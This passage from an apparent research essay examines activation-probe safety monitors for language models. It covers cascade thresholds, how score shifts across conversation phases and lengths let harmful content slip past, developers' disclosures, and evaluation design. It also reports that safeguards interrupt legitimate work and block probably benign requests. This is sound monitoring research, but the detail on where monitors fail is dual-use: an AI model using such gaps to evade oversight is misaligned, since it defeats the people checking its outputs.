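The 0.05% flagged includes any exchanges that were harmful, so the false positive rate can't be higher than that. But real traffic has no labels, so the number of harmful exchanges the system missed is unknown. An earlier cascade by the same researchers, which used a small language model instead of the probe, flagged only 0.036%. The probe's main advantage was an eightfold reduction in computation.

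A cascade tolerates some failures of transfer better than others. In the earlier example, harmful texts score 2 on average and harmless ones −2, with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of −0.4, the probe sends 5.5% of harmless texts and 99% of harmful ones to the second classifier. If all scores rise by 2 in some new phase of the text, it sends 66% of the harmless texts. The second classifier then costs twelve times as much to run, but the monitor still works.

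If all scores fall by 2 instead, the probe sends the larger model almost no harmless texts and only 66% of the harmful ones. The larger model can't catch the other 34%, however good it is. From the outside, this would look like a cost saving. A cascade built on Google's mean-pooled linear probe would probably have this problem with long prompts.

Developers can watch for both kinds of shift without labels by recording how often the probe passes texts on, separately for each phase and length. A sudden fall in this rate deserves as much attention as a sudden rise.

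Neither study shows that a probe-based monitor is robust to attackers who adapt to it, although testers found Anthropic's full system harder to get past than its predecessors.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

By autumn 2026, OpenAI was also using probes, which it calls activation classifiers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how they work in higher-risk uses. When the model's activations suggest it may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses its reply to the user while a separate check reviews the content. If the check confirms the harm, generation stops. Otherwise, the reply resumes. A false alarm from the probe is therefore relatively harmless, because the user only sees a delay.

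OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to find conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, which it sends to a specially trained reasoning model. These classifiers recognise a subject, which is easier than recognising an intention and less likely to fail when the model plays a role.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an internal system that runs similar classifiers at every token the model generates during certain kinds of training and evaluation, and passes suspicious activity to increasingly expensive automated investigators. The entire system adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. If the probes are anywhere near as small as those in the published studies, almost all of that added cost must come from the later stages.

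A classifier applied at every generated token presumably runs on reasoning, tool calls and answers. Published evidence is weakest on this kind of transfer between phases. OpenAI doesn't disclose the activation classifiers' error rates by phase or length, which layers they read, or whether they are linear.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. This would be consistent with false alarms becoming more likely as a text gets longer. But several monitors run at once, and OpenAI doesn't attribute the interruptions to any one of them.

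The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the classifiers guarding Fable against cyber misuse have a wider safety margin because the model is more capable. Anthropic explains elsewhere that a wider margin means blocking some requests that are probably benign, in exchange for more confidence that the classifiers catch the harmful ones. The summary doesn't specify whether these classifiers read activations.

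For a probe, such a margin means setting a lower threshold, and a shift in the scores can eliminate it. If a developer lowers the threshold by 1 and all scores fall by 1 in long conversations, those conversations have no margin left.

Kramár and colleagues at Google report that their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't disclose how those probes perform on real traffic.

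### What an evaluation has to contain

A developer first needs a list of the sites where the monitor will read. There are far too many tokens to list individually, so it makes sense to group them by phase and length. Four phases (user prompt, tool output, reasoning and answer) and three length ranges give 12 groups and a transfer matrix of 144 cells. If the probe reads one fixed layer, layers don't add to this number.

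Besides the AUROC, each cell should contain the detection and false positive rates at the threshold in use, and the detection rate after resetting the threshold to the intended false positive rate. Most of the error rates published in the Gemini study come from one row of such a matrix, for probes trained on short prompts, and only at the threshold in use, so the separation had to be estimated indirectly above.

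Each group also needs a native probe for comparison. The attention probe trained on both long and short prompts is nearly a native probe for long prompts. It missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of ordinary long prompts. The rolling-means probe, which was trained without long prompts, had rates of 3.03% and 1.23%, so there was little left to gain from training on them.

There is no such comparison for multi-turn conversations, where the rolling-means probe missed 26.25% of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% but flagged more harmless conversations. It is therefore hard to tell whether the probe transferred badly or the task is difficult.

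**Thresholds for each phase and length.** A monitor can have a low overall false positive rate and still be nearly unusable for one group of prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts are very long and the monitor wrongly flags 13.55% of those. This would add 0.14 percentage points to the share of all traffic flagged, almost three times the total for Anthropic's system, and people sending very long prompts would get a false alarm on about one in seven. When a monitor runs while the model is still writing its response, the final length is unknown, so the threshold has to depend on the number of tokens so far.

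Confirming a low false positive rate also requires many harmless texts in every group. If a monitor flags none of n harmless texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The Gemini study used about 800 ordinary long prompts, so the attention probe's measured rate of 0.0% only rules out rates above roughly 0.4%. Showing that a rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless texts per group.

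Ordinary traffic can provide the harmless texts used to set a threshold, but when the target flag rate is very low, the few real attacks in that traffic start to matter. If 0.05% of the traffic is harmful and scores high, a threshold chosen to flag the top 0.05% will fall among the attacks instead of just above the harmless texts. Someone therefore has to read the highest-scoring examples before setting the threshold.

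Each group needs matched examples that separate the property from its look-alikes. These include harmless texts on the same subjects as the harmful ones, and some conversations in which the model plays a role or follows unusual instructions, because truth probes reversed in these contexts. Without these examples, a probe that only detects topics can still produce an excellent matrix.

**Probes need retesting after every model update.** In the study of base models and their successors, AUROC barely changed, but the old thresholds flagged many more harmless prompts. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, because activations differ between models. Changes to the system prompt or available tools also alter the text the probe reads, so they require at least a threshold check.

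The test should cover the complete system as it runs in the product. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that software bugs could let attacks through, however good the classifier was. Such bugs can break a probe in more ways than they can break a classifier that reads text. For example, a probe will fail if the software passes it activations from the wrong layer.

### Why not retrain everywhere?

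One could object that studying how well an old probe transfers is unnecessary. Probes take little computation to train and a developer controls the model, so it seems simpler to train new ones on every phase and length.

This is right for known sites with labelled examples. Training on long prompts reduced the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.88% to 1.34%. This training costs 22 times as much, but a large company can afford to do it occasionally, and the probe costs no more to run afterwards.

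Long training had little benefit over a better pooling rule. On the weighted error that Kramár and colleagues used to compare all classifiers, the attention probe with long training scored 2.38% and the rolling-means probe 2.64%, which is hardly a difference given the wide error bars. The rolling-means probe also takes less compute to train, which is convenient during development, when researchers may want to train hundreds of versions. Google's automated search for new designs tried about 2,500.

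The improvement was also mostly limited to text like the new training data. With long training, the attention probe still missed 29.34% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 35.91% without it. Training data from "everywhere" therefore has to include every kind of text that matters, and some kinds have few examples. Harmful conversations that develop over many turns are rare, and those in the Gemini study were synthetic. There may be no reliable labels for a model's own deception, because nobody can be sure which passages of its reasoning are deceptive.

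A developer also can't train on sites that nobody has thought of. Lampinen's probe reversed on the topic of a conversation even after training meant to prevent such reversals, and new tools and longer tasks keep adding kinds of text that no training set contains. However often the developer retrains a probe, it will work on new kinds of text only if it transfers from the text it was trained on.

In practice, developers can retrain the probe where labels exist and hold out some kinds of text for testing. If a probe trained on ten groups of sites also works on two held-out groups, there is some reason to trust it on a thirteenth. If it fails on them, the developer learns this before release and can send that kind of text straight to the larger model until better training data is available.
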